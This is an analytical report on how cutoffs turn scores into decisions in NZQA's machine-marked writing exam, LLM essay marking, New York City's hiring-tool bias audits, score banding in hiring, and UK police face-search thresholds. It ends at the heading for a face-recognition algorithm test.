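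Ho and Reardon tested several ways of fitting the line or curve, using 490 real gaps between White and Black pupils from state NAEP results in 2003, 2005 and 2007. They had the full scores, so they could calculate the true V, then discard everything except the shares of pupils in four bands and see how close each method came. When they varied the spacing of the three cutoffs, the two best methods had average errors between −0.007 and +0.013, while the typical gap was about 0.75. Joining the points with straight lines did worse, and in simulations it understated large gaps by almost 10%.

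The typical error was between 0.025 and 0.029 with strict cutoffs like NAEP's own, which give little information about the lower half of the pupils. Some of the methods fail when a group has no pupils in the top or bottom band, unless one adds a pupil, or a fraction of one, to the empty band. A less reliable test also makes the gap look smaller, so comparing V between two tests requires correcting for their reliability.

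To measure how a gap changes over time, Ho and Reardon recommend estimating it separately in each year and subtracting, which avoids having to put both years' tests on a common scale. The result then includes the errors from both years. With strict cutoffs, the typical error in the change is nearly 0.04 if those errors are independent. That is small next to a gap of 0.75, but a gap that narrowed by 0.05 in a year would be hard to tell from one that had not narrowed.

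## Machine marking of a pass/fail writing exam in New Zealand

New Zealand's main school qualification, the National Certificate of Educational Achievement, has a literacy and numeracy requirement that includes a writing exam. The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA), a public body, runs the exam. Its official standard, *Write texts to communicate ideas and information* (2024), offers a single grade, Achieved, and everyone else gets Not Achieved. More than 55,000 pupils, most of them in Year 10, sat the exam in May 2025, according to NZQA's *Embracing AI in student assessments* (2025), and for the first time a computer marked their essays. The cutoff raises the same questions as in American schools, and machine marking also raises the question of whether the computer's errors push pupils from some groups across the cutoff more often than pupils from others.

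### From eight marks to one result

Each pupil writes two pieces, one of about 150 words and one of 250 to 300. A marker scores each piece from 0 to 4 on content, language, structure and accuracy (grammar, spelling and punctuation). A 2 means weak evidence of the skill, and a 3 means sufficient evidence. NZQA sets a new cutoff for every exam, and for writing it starts with the Angoff method.

NZQA's *Official Information Act Request* (2024) gives the pass marks for the two exams in 2023, when people still marked the essays. In the first, a pupil needed at least 23 of the 32 marks for the two pieces of writing, and 30 of 42 including the multiple-choice questions. In the second, a pupil needed 5 out of 8 for each of content, language and structure, 7.5 out of 12 for accuracy, and 25 out of 36 overall.

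Eight marks of 3 add up to 24, so under the first rule a pupil could pass with one 2 and seven 3s, but any further 2 would have to be offset by a 4. Under the second rule, two 2s for structure would fail a pupil regardless of the other marks. Under both rules, a result near the cutoff depends heavily on whether each mark is a 2 or a 3.

NZQA used a commercial scoring model for the live exams in 2025 and switched to its own in May 2026. Its own model is a language model trained on human-marked essays to predict their marks. Human markers give whole numbers, but the model returns scores with two decimal places, such as 2.47.

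### How closely the model matches human markers

Before the switch, NZQA commissioned an outside check from the New Zealand Council for Educational Research. *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance* (Dong, Darr and Lawes, 2026) compared the new model's scores with human marks on 37,469 essays from the May 2025 exam. The researchers rounded the model's scores to the nearest whole mark and merged 0 with 1. Pupils sat one of two versions of the exam in different weeks, with four writing tasks in all.

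The table gives the results for accuracy in the first task of week 1. It is a confusion matrix, which shows how many essays received each combination of marks.

| | Model gave 1 | Model gave 2 | Model gave 3 | Model gave 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gave 1 | 459 | 246 | 0 | 0 |
| Human gave 2 | 107 | 3,354 | 1,242 | 1 |
| Human gave 3 | 1 | 929 | 4,127 | 45 |
| Human gave 4 | 1 | 2 | 233 | 36 |

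The marks agreed exactly for 74% of these essays, and for 79.7% on average across all tasks and elements. Nearly all the others were one mark apart. But two markers who mostly give 2s and 3s will often agree by luck, so researchers usually report quadratic weighted kappa, which allows for chance:

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ.

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that received i from the human and j from the model, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if each had given the same marks at random. Squaring the difference makes a two-mark disagreement count four times as much as a one-mark one. In the table above, the squared disagreements add up to 2,827, compared with about 8,630 expected by chance, so κ is 1 − 2,827/8,630, or 0.672. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

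The average kappa across all tasks and elements was 0.717. Dong and colleagues put the usual figure for two human markers at about 0.6, so the model agreed with the human markers more than they would typically agree with each other. But kappa gives the same weight to a disagreement between 3 and 4 as to one between 2 and 3, although the second is more likely to make a pupil fail.

The model was also slightly stricter than the human markers, with an average mark of 2.58 against 2.66, and its marks varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.64 against 0.74. The researchers attribute the lower average mainly to essays that humans marked 4 and the model marked 3. A 3 still counts as sufficient evidence, but a pupil may need a 4 to offset a 2.

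### Between a 2 and a 3

In the table, 1,242 essays got a 2 from humans and a 3 from the model, and 929 got a 3 from humans and a 2 from the model. These are a fifth of the essays, but the differences mostly cancel out. Humans gave 49.8% of the essays a 3 or better and the model gave 52.7%, while the average mark was 2.44 from humans and 2.43 from the model.

They don't always cancel out so well. The next table adds two other tasks, one from May 2026, when the model was marking the live exam. The 2026 figures come from the council's second review, *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026). The averages use the model's unrounded scores, and the percentages are calculated from the reviews' confusion matrices.

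| Accuracy marks | Human average | Model average | Human 3 or better | Model 3 or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, week 1, first task | 2.44 | 2.43 | 49.8% | 52.7% |
| 2025, week 2, first task | 2.36 | 2.40 | 44.2% | 50.6% |
| 2026, week 1, second task | 2.31 | 2.28 | 34.7% | 22.7% |

In the last row, the averages differ by 0.03 and the shares by 12 percentage points. The model gave a 2 to 1,509 of the 2,693 essays that humans gave a 3. This task was the most extreme, and the shares differed by no more than a percentage point in the other two tasks from 2025. But in all four tasks from 2026, the share of essays given a 3 or better for accuracy was 3 to 12 percentage points lower under the model than under human markers, though the averages never differed by more than 0.05.

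Rounding explains much of this. An essay with a human mark of 3 and a machine score of 2.4 loses 0.6 in the unrounded average but a whole mark after rounding. When many scores are just below 2.5, rounding lowers them all to 2. In the 2026 task, rounding lowered the model's average from 2.28 to 2.19. The model also gave more 4s than the humans did, which raised its average but not the number of essays at 3 or better.

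Even the rule for rounding exact halves can matter. By default, the programming languages Python and R round 2.5 to the nearest even number, 2, whereas Dong and colleagues rounded it up to 3. The model's median score for accuracy in the first task of week 2 in 2025 was 2.50.

Rounding can change a pupil's total considerably. Suppose the model gives one pupil 2.6 for each of the eight marks and another pupil 2.4. Their totals are 20.8 and 19.2, and both fail under the first rule of 2023, which required 23. After rounding, the totals are 24 and 16, so the first pupil passes and the second falls 7 short. The researchers rounded the scores only to compare them with human marks, and they advise NZQA to round consistently wherever it has to round.

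A narrower spread can also change pass rates while group averages stay the same. For example, suppose two groups have normally distributed marks averaging 2.66 and 2.36, and the cutoff is 2.5. With the human markers' spread of 0.74, 58.6% of one group and 42.5% of the other pass, a gap of 16 percentage points. With the model's spread of 0.64, 59.9% and 41.3% pass, and the gap grows to 18.5 points. If the difference between the averages also shrank in the same proportion as the spread, the gap in pass rates would hardly change.

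In 2026 the model's marks for each element were still slightly less spread out than the humans', but its totals for each piece were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2.44 against 2.29. This is because its marks for content, language and structure are more strongly correlated, at 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for human markers. A rule with a separate minimum for each element, like the second rule in 2023, would therefore have less effect under machine marking, because the model seldom gives the uneven marks that such a rule is meant to catch.

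### What "no bias" means here

Dong and colleagues compared the model with human markers for boys and girls, Māori and non-Māori pupils, Pacific and non-Pacific pupils, and pupils facing more, moderate or fewer socioeconomic barriers. They found "no evidence of demographic bias". Agreement (kappa) was 0.657 for Māori pupils and 0.640 for non-Māori pupils, 0.662 for Pacific pupils and 0.643 for non-Pacific pupils, and 0.697 for pupils facing more barriers and 0.652 for those facing fewer.

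The largest difference in kappa was between boys, at 0.739, and girls, at 0.674. This probably reflects little difference in the quality of the marking, because exact agreement was almost the same, at 80.0% for boys and 79.3% for girls. Kappa tends to be higher when marks are more spread out, because chance agreement is then less likely.

Exact agreement is reported as 73.9% for Māori pupils, 74.4% for everyone else and 79.7% for all pupils. These figures can't all be right if they come from the same calculation, because the overall figure would have to fall between the other two. Small differences in agreement between these groups are therefore unreliable.

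The gap between the groups' average scores was wider under the model's marking than under human marking in 18 of 24 comparisons. The biggest change was in the second task of week 1, where Pacific pupils were 0.931 behind other pupils under human marking and 1.039 behind under the model, a gap about 12% wider. Dong and colleagues describe all the changes as smaller than 0.1, but this one is 0.108.

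In 2026 the model's gap was wider in 23 of 24 comparisons. In one task the gap for Pacific pupils grew from 0.124 to 0.162, and the gap between pupils facing more and fewer barriers grew from 0.221 to 0.276. Dong and Darr see no large new disparity, which fairly describes the size of the changes. But their direction is very consistent, even allowing for the overlap between comparisons, which means they are not 24 separate pieces of evidence.

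Neither review gives pass rates by group, under human marks or the model's, or shows how often the model would wrongly fail or pass pupils in each group. Pupils receive a pass or fail, and small differences in average marks don't rule out meaningful differences in those results. If a model moves one essay in ten from a 3 to a 2, the average falls by 0.1 and the share at 3 or better falls by 10 percentage points. In the accuracy marks from 2026, that share fell by 12 points with almost no change in the average. Nobody has reported whether such shifts affect all groups equally.

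NZQA already holds both sets of marks, the pupils' groups and the cutoffs, so it could apply the actual pass rule to each set of marks for every pupil in the sample and count how many results change in each group.

Even that would treat the human mark as correct. A model that learns from human marks will also learn any tendency to mark one group harshly, and its marks will still agree with the human ones. Random human error is easier to deal with. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) describes a measure that accounts for errors in the human ratings when judging how well a model predicts them, but it can't remove a bias that the human markers share.

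### Human re-marking near the boundary

In the May 2025 exam, NZQA had 43 experienced markers re-mark the work of pupils near the boundary between Achieved and Not Achieved, without seeing the machine's scores. They also re-marked every response the model had flagged as low-confidence. If either of a pupil's two pieces qualified for re-marking, they re-marked both. NZQA counts 20,128 re-marked responses, equal to more than 36% of the number of pupils who sat the exam. Where the two marks differ, the human one stands, according to NZQA's *Marking for Literacy, Numeracy, Te Reo Matatini me te Pāngarau*.

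This is a sensible use of markers' time, since errors near a cutoff are the most likely to change a result. NZQA also found that the machine was less accurate there. The commercial model then in use exactly matched human marks only 64.9% of the time.

But the council's researchers studied the re-marked essays, which limits what their findings can show. For most of these essays, a human mark would replace the model's. The model's mark does count for pupils further from the boundary, but the reviews include few of them. The 2026 sample helps a little, because it added as many as 1,000 scripts that the model had marked very low or very high.

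Which pupils count as near the boundary also depends on the machine's score. If the model marks a pupil far too low, the score falls below the re-marking range, and no human marker sees the essay unless the model flags it as uncertain. If the model marks one group too low, more of that group's capable pupils will be missed. Groups also tend to look more alike than they are in a sample chosen for having similar scores, so the small gaps in the reviews can't be taken as the gaps among all pupils.

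Dong and Darr recommend adding a random sample of 500 to 1,000 scripts, which would show the model's overall performance much more accurately. Comparing groups would still require extra scripts from the smaller ones. About 18% of the essays in the 2026 sample came from Pacific pupils, so 1,000 random scripts might include 180 of theirs. If half of those deserved to pass and the model wrongly failed 10% of them, the margin of error on that 10% would be about 6 percentage points either way.

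The same review suggests that, because agreement between humans and the model is high, NZQA could re-mark fewer essays near the boundary, or let markers check the model's scores instead of marking blind. The accuracy marks from 2026 are a good argument against this. In one task the model's score differed from more than half of the 3s that humans had given, and a marker who sees a 2 on the screen may well leave it unchanged.

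### Degree classes and English learners

Two other studies each cover part of what is missing from the New Zealand evidence. One examined the effects of using cutoffs to turn machine marks into grades, but did not compare demographic groups. The other compared groups but applied no cutoff.

The first is OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment* (2026), from a project led from the University of Cambridge. The researchers had three general-purpose language models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, mark 761 psychology essays from three British universities. The essays already had official marks out of 100, which correspond to degree classes, with a First starting at 70. Unlike NZQA's model, these models had not been trained on thousands of marked examples from the same exam. Instead, the researchers tried 27 versions of the instructions for each model and combined the three models'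 marks.

| University | Average difference from the human mark | Same degree class |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 5.2 marks | 63% |
| Nottingham | 5.2 marks | 53% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 8.3 marks | 35% |

The machine marks differed from the human marks by the same amount on average at Cambridge and Nottingham, but the degree class matched 10 percentage points more often at Cambridge. The same average error can produce more or fewer mismatches, depending on how the marks are spread around the boundaries and which essays have the largest errors.

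The models also pulled marks towards the middle, much more strongly than NZQA's did. Their marks had between 47% and 82% of the spread of human marks, and instructions written to prevent this did not fix it. If a marker halved every essay's distance from 60, an essay would have to be worth 80 to get the 70 needed for a First, while an essay worth 30 would get 45 and pass. The average mark could stay the same while both Firsts and fails became rare.

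The models agreed with one another more closely than with the human markers, but they shared the tendency to give marks near the middle, so their agreement did not rule out this problem. They also gave higher marks to longer essays with more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences, although these features were almost unrelated to the human marks. That could disadvantage students writing in a second language, but OPRAISE has no results by group to test this.

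Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, compared English learners with other pupils. They used 21 written questions from California's grade 8 science test, each marked 0, 1 or 2. For each question, they trained the same language model on four equal-sized sets of answers: English learners only, other pupils only, a half-and-half mix, and a mix in natural proportions (about 15% English learners).

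With a lot of data, the choice made little difference. On the six questions with about 30,000 answers from English learners, the median gap between the two groups' average marks was 0.539 under human marking and 0.543 under the model trained on the natural mix. Guo and colleagues conclude that machine scoring neither adds bias nor distorts the gap when there is enough training data.

Their tests were not well suited to finding a change in the gap, though. They compared the human and machine gaps question by question with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, but the middle group, questions with about 1,000 answers from English learners, had only five questions. With five pairs, this test can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so the result would have missed the usual 0.05 threshold even if the model had widened the gap on all five.

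They also measured accuracy for all pupils together. If 15% of the pupils are English learners and the model is 10 percentage points less accurate for them than for the rest, overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 points. Reporting accuracy separately for each group would have shown the difference.

On the ten questions with only about 200 answers from English learners, the median gap was 0.490 under human marking but 0.143 under the model trained only on English learners' answers. However, this model's median accuracy was only 54%, compared with 76% for the model trained on the natural mix. On at least one question its gap was exactly zero, as it would be if the model gave every pupil the same mark. Guo and colleagues warn that a smaller gap may not mean less bias, and they recommend training on enough answers in the natural proportions.

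## Hiring scores and New York City's audit rule

Many employers use software that scores job applicants, for example by rating from 0 to 100 how well a résumé fits the job. A vendor usually supplies the software, and each employer decides how high an applicant must score to get an interview. A tool with fifty customers may therefore have fifty cutoffs, which makes it hard for a regulator to get one figure for how evenly the tool treats different groups.

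### The four-fifths rule

American regulators usually compare hiring rates using the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Federal guidelines issued in 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, "as evidence of adverse impact". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces much of the federal law on workplace discrimination, has called this "merely a rule of thumb". In the paper's example, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The women's ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the employer just meets the rule. If only 39 women advanced, the ratio would be 0.78 and the employer would not meet it.

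Whether an employer meets the rule depends on the cutoff as well as the scores. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply. Both groups' scores follow normal curves with equal spread, but the women's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. The table gives cutoffs in standard deviations from the men's average.

| Cutoff | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
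| −1 | 8,413 | 7,881 | 0.94 | Met |
| −0.1 (the median) | 5,398 | 4,602 | 0.85 | Met |
| +1 | 1,587 | 1,151 | 0.73 | Not met |

As with Scanlan's four employers, the ratio falls as hiring gets more selective. With these scores, it drops below 0.8 once the employer takes fewer than about a third of applicants. An employer that fails the rule could meet it by interviewing more people, without changing the software.

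### The median in Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The law applies when an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

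The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the required calculations. If a tool selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor compares the groups' selection rates. If it scores applicants, the auditor calculates each group's "scoring rate", the rate at which its members "receive a score above the sample's median score". A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate "divided by the scoring rate for the highest scoring category". Auditors do this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

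The calculation does not use the employer's cutoff. In the department's example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 50 of 92 men and 34 of 76 women score above the median. These rates, 54.3% and 44.7%, have a ratio of 0.82. If the scores follow normal curves with equal spread, the rates imply a gap of 0.24 standard deviations between the men's and women's averages. An employer who interviewed only the top tenth of these applicants would then have a ratio of about 0.65.

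The audit also depends on the form of the software's output. If the software returns "interview" or "reject", the auditor measures real selection rates, but if the same software returned the underlying score and left the cutoff to the employer, the auditor would use the median score as the cutoff.

When scores are coarse, the median may not split applicants in half. Suppose a tool gives one to five stars, 40% of applicants get three, and 30% get more. The median is three stars, so only 30% of applicants score above it, and the audit in effect tests a much stricter cutoff than one that half the applicants would pass.

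### Different scores with the same median

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection first proposed comparing average scores, then switched to the median in December 2022. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that neither measure can reliably detect bias. They worked at Holistic AI, a London company that also conducts these audits. The company warned in January 2023 that the median could be misleading when the distribution of scores has two peaks, in a comment published with the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

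Their paper gives three artificial examples, each with two groups scored on a scale centred near 50. The table uses one version of each and adds a high cutoff to show what an employer might see.

| Group A's scores | Group B's scores | Ratio at the median | High cutoff | A passes | B passes | Ratio at the high cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 50, standard deviation 6 | Mean 50, standard deviation 14 | 1.00 | 60 | 4.8% | 23.8% | 0.20 |
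| Mean 50, standard deviation 10 | Half around 20, half around 80 | 1.00 | 70 | 2.3% | 42.1% | 0.05 |
| Half around 30, half around 70 | Half around 30, half around 80 | 1.00 | 75 | 5.3% | 44.7% | 0.12 |

In the first two examples, a low cutoff puts the other group at a disadvantage. With a cutoff of 30 in the second example, 98% of group A passes but only 58% of group B does. In the third example, the lower-scoring halves of the two groups have identical scores, so pass rates differ only when the cutoff is above the median.

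The abandoned comparison of averages does no better, with ratios of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.91. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. Averages of 40 and 50 give a ratio of 0.80, but adding 100 points to everyone's score raises it to 0.93 without changing who gets a job.

Few real tools are likely to produce scores as odd as those in the second example. The first example is more plausible, because a tool that measures one group more noisily than another will produce unequal spreads. It shows that a group can have a ratio of 1 at the median and still be at a large disadvantage at the cutoff an employer uses, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

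### A company that cut its scores at 50

Filippi and colleagues also used data from a recruitment company that had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and passed those above 50. After removing incomplete records, they had 77,460 candidates. For each model, they calculated impact ratios by sex and by ethnicity, using first the median and then 50 as the cutoff, and looked for groups that met the four-fifths rule at one cutoff but not the other.

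They expected few differences, since 50 is the middle of the scale and would also be the median if scores were symmetrical around it. The two cutoffs gave different results in 4 of the 20 comparisons, all of them by ethnicity.

| Model | Group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at 50 | Which cutoff fails the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 0.800 | 0.786 | 50 |
| 2 | Asian | 0.799 | 0.912 | Median |
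| 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 | 50 |
| 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 | 50 |

The disagreement over model 1 is trivial, because the ratio moved by only 0.014 and happened to cross 0.8. The disagreement over model 3 is important. An auditor following the city's rule would have reported a ratio of 0.852 for candidates of two or more ethnicities, comfortably above four-fifths. But at the company's actual cutoff, these candidates passed at less than three-quarters of the rate of Asian candidates, the group with the highest pass rate.

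Every other group that trailed Asian candidates under model 3 also had a lower ratio at 50 than at the median, which suggests that 50 was the stricter cutoff. But their ratios fell by only about 0.02, compared with 0.106 for candidates of two or more ethnicities. A uniform shift in scores would not produce such different drops. Many of that group's scores may have been between the median and 50, or the group may have been small enough for a few candidates to change its ratio noticeably. The published tables give no group sizes or margins of error, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right.

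Model 2 shows the opposite error. An auditor using the median would have found a possible problem for Asian candidates that did not exist at the cutoff in use. The median can therefore make an employer look better or worse than its actual cutoff would, depending on which side of the median that cutoff falls and how each group's scores are spread.

### Averaging over all cutoffs

Filippi and colleagues propose two measures that use every possible cutoff. Write R(p) for a group's impact ratio when the lowest-scoring share p of all applicants fails, and π(p) for the weight given to that failure rate, with the weights adding up to 1. Then

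AucDI = ∫₀¹ R(p) π(p) dp

PfDI = ∫₀¹ 1[R(p) ≥ 0.8] π(p) dp.

The term 1[R(p) ≥ 0.8] equals 1 when the group meets the four-fifths rule and 0 otherwise. If all failure rates get equal weight, AucDI is the average impact ratio and PfDI is the share of failure rates at which the group meets the rule. The paper tentatively suggests 0.8 as the pass mark for both.

These two measures can disagree. For the men and women in the first table, who are 0.2 standard deviations apart, AucDI is about 0.84, which passes, and PfDI is about 0.68, which fails. PfDI is stricter here because the ratio is below 0.8 whenever fewer than a third of applicants succeed. PfDI also brings back the problem it was supposed to solve, because it counts a ratio of 0.79 as a complete failure and 0.80 as a complete success.

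The company's data show a more serious weakness in AucDI. For candidates of two or more ethnicities, AucDI was 0.828 under model 3 and 0.839 under model 5. Both values pass, even though the group failed the four-fifths rule at the real cutoff of 50 under both models. Better ratios at cutoffs that the company did not use had raised the average. PfDI flagged both cases, but it also flagged Asian candidates under model 2, who had a passing ratio of 0.912 at the real cutoff.

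An employer who expects to reject between 80% and 95% of applicants could improve the measures by putting all the weight on that range. If the employer knows the exact failure rate, both measures need only the ratio at that rate. Filippi and colleagues used equal weights throughout, and they accept that testing the actual pass/fail decisions is better when the cutoff is known. Their measures are more useful to a vendor who does not know which cutoffs its customers will use, though a plot of R(p) would show those customers more than a single average. Other measures over whole distributions do not use the four-fifths rule.

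### Published audits and enforcement

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published between July 2023, when the law took effect, and November 2024. They call using the median "unrealistic" because employers set their own thresholds. They recommend measuring disparities across the full range of scores. A few reports already gave results at several selection thresholds for the same tool and data, and the groups' selection rates sometimes differed between thresholds.

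The law lets employers pool their data, so an audit on one company's website may describe mostly other companies' applicants, who faced different cutoffs for different jobs. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that found tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. Some auditors had no applicant data and used invented test data. At least one generated scores with a random-number function, which would give every large group a ratio close to 1 at all but extreme cutoffs.

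Fifty-three percent of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, though none of these ratios came from comparing men and women alone. The 53% figure is hard to interpret because an audit may report more than 20 ratios, many for small groups, and compares each group with whichever group did best. In one of the department's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, giving a ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.90.

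The ratios are also uncertain because, in 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each group's ratio could be if all of an audit's applicants with missing data belonged to that group, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

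Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so a low one has no automatic consequence. An employer breaks the law by failing to commission an audit, publish the results or notify applicants, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The city department that enforces the law had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department.

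The department agreed to most of the recommended changes and now has a more aggressive leader. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert for the law firm's clients, describes a larger budget, a new data analysis division and an early focus on algorithmic decision-making under Commissioner Sam Levine. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees. Federal policy has moved the other way. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, accuses the Trump administration of attacking the legal protection against hiring practices that disadvantage a group without good reason. Tougher enforcement in New York would produce more audits with fewer mistakes, but auditors of scoring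 tools would still have to use the median.

### Choosing a limit for the ratio

The impact ratio is a continuous score, and the four-fifths rule splits it into two categories. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, show how much the choice of limit matters. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which language models ranked résumés for real job descriptions. The résumés were equally qualified and had names that suggested the applicant's race and sex. For one model, GritLM, they compared how often Black and White men were among the 50 top-ranked candidates in each scenario, dividing the lower selection rate by the higher.

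The average ratio was 0.763, and individual scenarios ranged from 0.042 to 1. The share of scenarios that counted as discriminatory was 55.41% with a limit of 0.8, but only 20.72% with a limit of 0.666. Sampling error was little more than one percentage point either way, so the choice of limit mattered far more than the amount of data. Wilson and colleagues suggest reporting the chance of harm as a range, from 19.67% to 56.70%.

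If both groups have the same number of candidates, only three splits of the 50 places fall between the two limits: 22 to 28, 21 to 29, and 20 to 30. These splits would account for the 35% of scenarios that change category.

There is no strong reason to treat either limit as the right one. The 0.8 limit comes from legal custom. The 0.666 limit comes from a statistical test in which the researchers count 20 places against 30 as the smallest significant difference. That holds if each group has 40 candidates, but in a very large pool the smallest significant difference is 18 against 32, which would put the limit at 0.56.

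Chance alone also produces many low ratios when there are only 50 places. If a fair lottery filled them from a large pool with equal numbers of Black and White men, the ratio would fall below 0.8 in about 48% of draws and below 0.666 in about 12%. A smaller pool would make uneven draws rarer. So the 55% figure doesn't measure how often the model was biased, especially since the ratio doesn't show which group did worse. The original experiment gives better evidence of bias. White-associated names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of its tests, and Black-associated names had one in 8.6%.

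### Treating close scores as ties

Personnel psychologists have also tried to reduce gaps between groups by changing how employers use scores. Some American job agencies used to rank applicants only against others of the same race, until the Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned adjusting test scores, or using different cutoffs, by race or sex. *Statistical Implications of Six Methods of Test Score Use in Personnel Selection* (Cascio, Outtz and colleagues, 1991) proposed that employers treat scores as tied if measurement error could explain the difference, then choose among the tied applicants on other grounds.

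The usual width of such a band is

1.96 × σ × √(2(1 − r)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and r is the test's reliability. The square root of 2 is there because both of the scores in a comparison contain error. With r = 0.8, the band is 1.24 standard deviations wide, starting from the best applicant's score. A fixed band stays in place until the employer has hired everyone in it. A sliding band, which Cascio and colleagues favoured, moves down as soon as the employer hires the top scorer, so it always starts from the best applicant who remains.

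Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for ten jobs. The groups' average scores are half a standard deviation apart, and the best score is 3.2 standard deviations above the higher group's average. Hiring strictly by score would give about eight jobs to the higher group and two to the lower. A fixed band would extend from the best score down to 1.96 standard deviations above the higher group's average and contain about 25 applicants from that group and 7 from the lower.

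The result now depends on how the employer breaks the ties. Drawing ten names at random gives the lower group 2.2 jobs on average instead of 1.9, but it also lowers the average score of those hired from about 2.7 to 2.3, a large drop for such a small gain. If the employer instead prefers members of the lower group within the band, all seven of them get jobs. In simulations published in 1991, Sackett and Roth also found that preference within the band mattered much more than banding itself.

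Random choice has so little effect because it works like a lower cutoff followed by a lottery. Each group's share of the jobs matches its share of the band, and the lower-scoring group is still scarce there. Tie-breakers such as experience or an interview help more only if the lower-scoring group does relatively well on them. If the gap is as large on the interview as on the test, using the interview mostly replaces one disadvantage with another.

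A more reliable test also leaves the employer less choice. With r = 0.95, the top band would hold only about six people, and all of them would get jobs. Hiring many people can have the same effect. With r = 0.8, the first two fixed bands contain about 347 applicants, so an employer with that many vacancies would hire the same people with or without bands, whatever the tie-breaker.

Frank Schmidt, a leading researcher on employment tests, argued against treating close scores as ties in *Why All Banding Procedures in Personnel Selection Are Logically Flawed* (1991). If a score of 1.97 ties with the top score because the difference might be due to error, then 1.95 should also tie with 1.97, yet the band excludes 1.95. Applied consistently, the principle would tie each score to the next until everyone was tied. Schmidt also argued that a higher score is still the best available sign of better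 performance, even when the difference is not statistically significant.

Cascio and his colleagues replied that employers have aims besides the highest possible test score, including a diverse workforce. Schmidt seems right that measurement error does not make two applicants equally promising. But every pass mark separates people with almost identical scores, so the objection that a band's edge is arbitrary applies to any cutoff. The stronger objection is that the statistics determine who is in the band, while the tie-breaker accounts for most of the reduction in the gap. An employer who wants that reduction has to defend the tie-breaker itself. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed San Francisco's police department to use race as one of several factors when promoting officers within a band.

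## The match threshold in the UK police face database

British police can search the Police National Database for the face of an unknown suspect. Software compares the suspect's picture with about 19 million custody images, which are photographs police took of people they had detained, and a cutoff determines which of those faces an investigator sees. A mistake can harm someone who has no connection to the case but whose old photograph resembles the suspect.

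Police forces and other agencies make about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of independent tests on the software. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, buys the software. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, has twice changed the cutoff, usually called the face-match threshold.

### From similarity scores to a list of candidates

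A search starts with a probe image, such as a still from a security camera. The software compares it with every reference image in the database and gives each pair a similarity score. It then ranks the reference images by score, drops those below the threshold T, and returns up to R of the rest. An operator checks the resulting list and passes any match to an investigating officer, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office.

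Engineers test such a system with two kinds of search. In a mated search, the person in the probe image also has a photograph in the database. In a non-mated search, they don't, so everyone the software returns is the wrong person. Each kind has its own rate:

TPIR(N, R, T) = mated searches that return the right person / all mated searches

FPIR(N, T) = non-mated searches that return anyone above T / all non-mated searches.

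TPIR is the true positive identification rate, FPIR is the false positive identification rate, and N is the number of reference images. The false negative rate is 1 − TPIR. Raising the threshold T can only remove people from the list, so FPIR and TPIR each fall or stay the same. A higher threshold therefore means fewer false positives and more false negatives.

FPIR counts searches, so a search that returns one wrong face counts the same as one that returns fifty. When researchers split it by group, they use the group of the person in the probe image, but the risk falls on whoever wrongly appears in the list, usually but not always someone of the same sex and ethnicity.

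### The test of the Cognitec algorithm

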